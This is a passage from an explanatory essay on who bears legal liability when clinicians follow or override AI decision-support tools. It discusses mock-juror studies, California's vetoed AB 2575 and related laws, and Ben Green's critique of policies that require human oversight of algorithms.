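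Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result may also matter. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, about three quarters of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with about half when the radiologist had first read the scan without AI. A clinician who records her own assessment before seeing a risk score may therefore be easier to defend.

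These participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a real jury would. Jurors can also imagine that a careful doctor would have seen the bleeding on a scan, but nobody can see a future suicide attempt in a patient's record. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to verdicts in mental health cases. The penalty for overriding a correct warning is more likely to apply in those cases, because the warning would be just as easy to show to a jury.

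### Shifting blame between clinicians and developers

AB 2575 would have given clinicians in California some protection from liability for AI errors. Supporters quoted by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) argued that health workers should not be liable for these errors when they use their judgment "to either follow or override the AI model". The final bill was narrower, with one part on employment and another on lawsuits (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026).

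The first part would have stopped employers from punishing a worker "based solely on" her decision to override or rely on clinical decision support. She would still have had to meet the ordinary standard of care, but an employer could not have justified punishing her by citing a policy that required staff to defer to the software.

The second part of the bill would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from using a defence called superseding cause. A defendant who uses this defence argues that someone else's later act was so significant that it broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. For example, a developer whose model gave a suicidal patient a low score might argue that the clinician should have overridden it, and would owe nothing if the defence succeeded. Under the bill, a jury could still have assigned, say, 30% of the fault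 to the clinician, but the developer could not have avoided liability for its own share by blaming the clinician.

The bill would not have protected clinicians from being sued. Its limit on this defence would not have applied in malpractice suits against licensed people who provide direct care, and defendants could still have presented evidence that others were at fault. The bill would mainly have let patients hold the developer or hospital responsible as well.

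In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), opponents told senators that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make decisions about it. Most hospitals may intend to use it that way, but if the software only assists, the clinician is the obvious person to blame when its advice is wrong.

According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. Both objections are reasonable. An employer can nearly always find a second reason to discipline someone, and a commissioner assessing that reason may end up examining the worker's clinical decision. The bill tried to avoid this by leaving questions of malpractice to courts and licensing boards.

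Neither objection applies to the part about superseding cause. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that the veto message did not discuss that part, so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents developers from escaping liability by claiming that their AI acted autonomously, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025). Developers can still try to blame the clinician who used the software. Compensation should soon be easier for European patients to get. Under a directive that applies from December 2026, software counts as a product, so someone harmed by a defective system can claim against its maker without proving negligence.

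### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Most of these laws assume that a person with the power to correct an algorithm will be able to do so. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some prohibited decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stressed that staff could override the algorithm, and some required staff involvement to be meaningful.

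Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They are poor at judging whether an algorithm's advice is right, and they often override it in the wrong cases. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use and letting its owners blame frontline staff when it fails. He would instead require the agency to justify an algorithm before using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, with both open to public review.

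The experiments with wrong advice support much of his argument, since the nurses who accepted half of the wrong recommendations were free to reject them all. His criticism also applies to AB 1979, because a hospital can preserve a clinician's ability to disagree without showing that she ever notices an error.

One reply is that people can oversee algorithms in some conditions, though not in others. Allegheny County's hotline workers, for example, caught many falsely low scores when they had other information to compare them with. Oversight that catches only some errors can still be worth having if it doesn't introduce too many new ones.

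In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that a person may be involved in an automated decision for reasons other than correcting it, such as treating people with dignity, explaining the result or taking responsibility for it. Lawmakers should therefore decide which of these jobs they want the person to do and provide the means to do it. For example, a patient in despair may well benefit from speaking to a clinician, even if the clinician would have chosen the same service as the software.

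But a kind conversation does not correct a wrong referral, and a clinician cannot fairly take responsibility for a decision she had no time to examine. Green's proposal also lets services keep their clinicians. A law based on it could require a service to run blind reassessments and publish how often its clinicians missed the software's errors. Neither AB 1979 nor SB 503 requires such a test.
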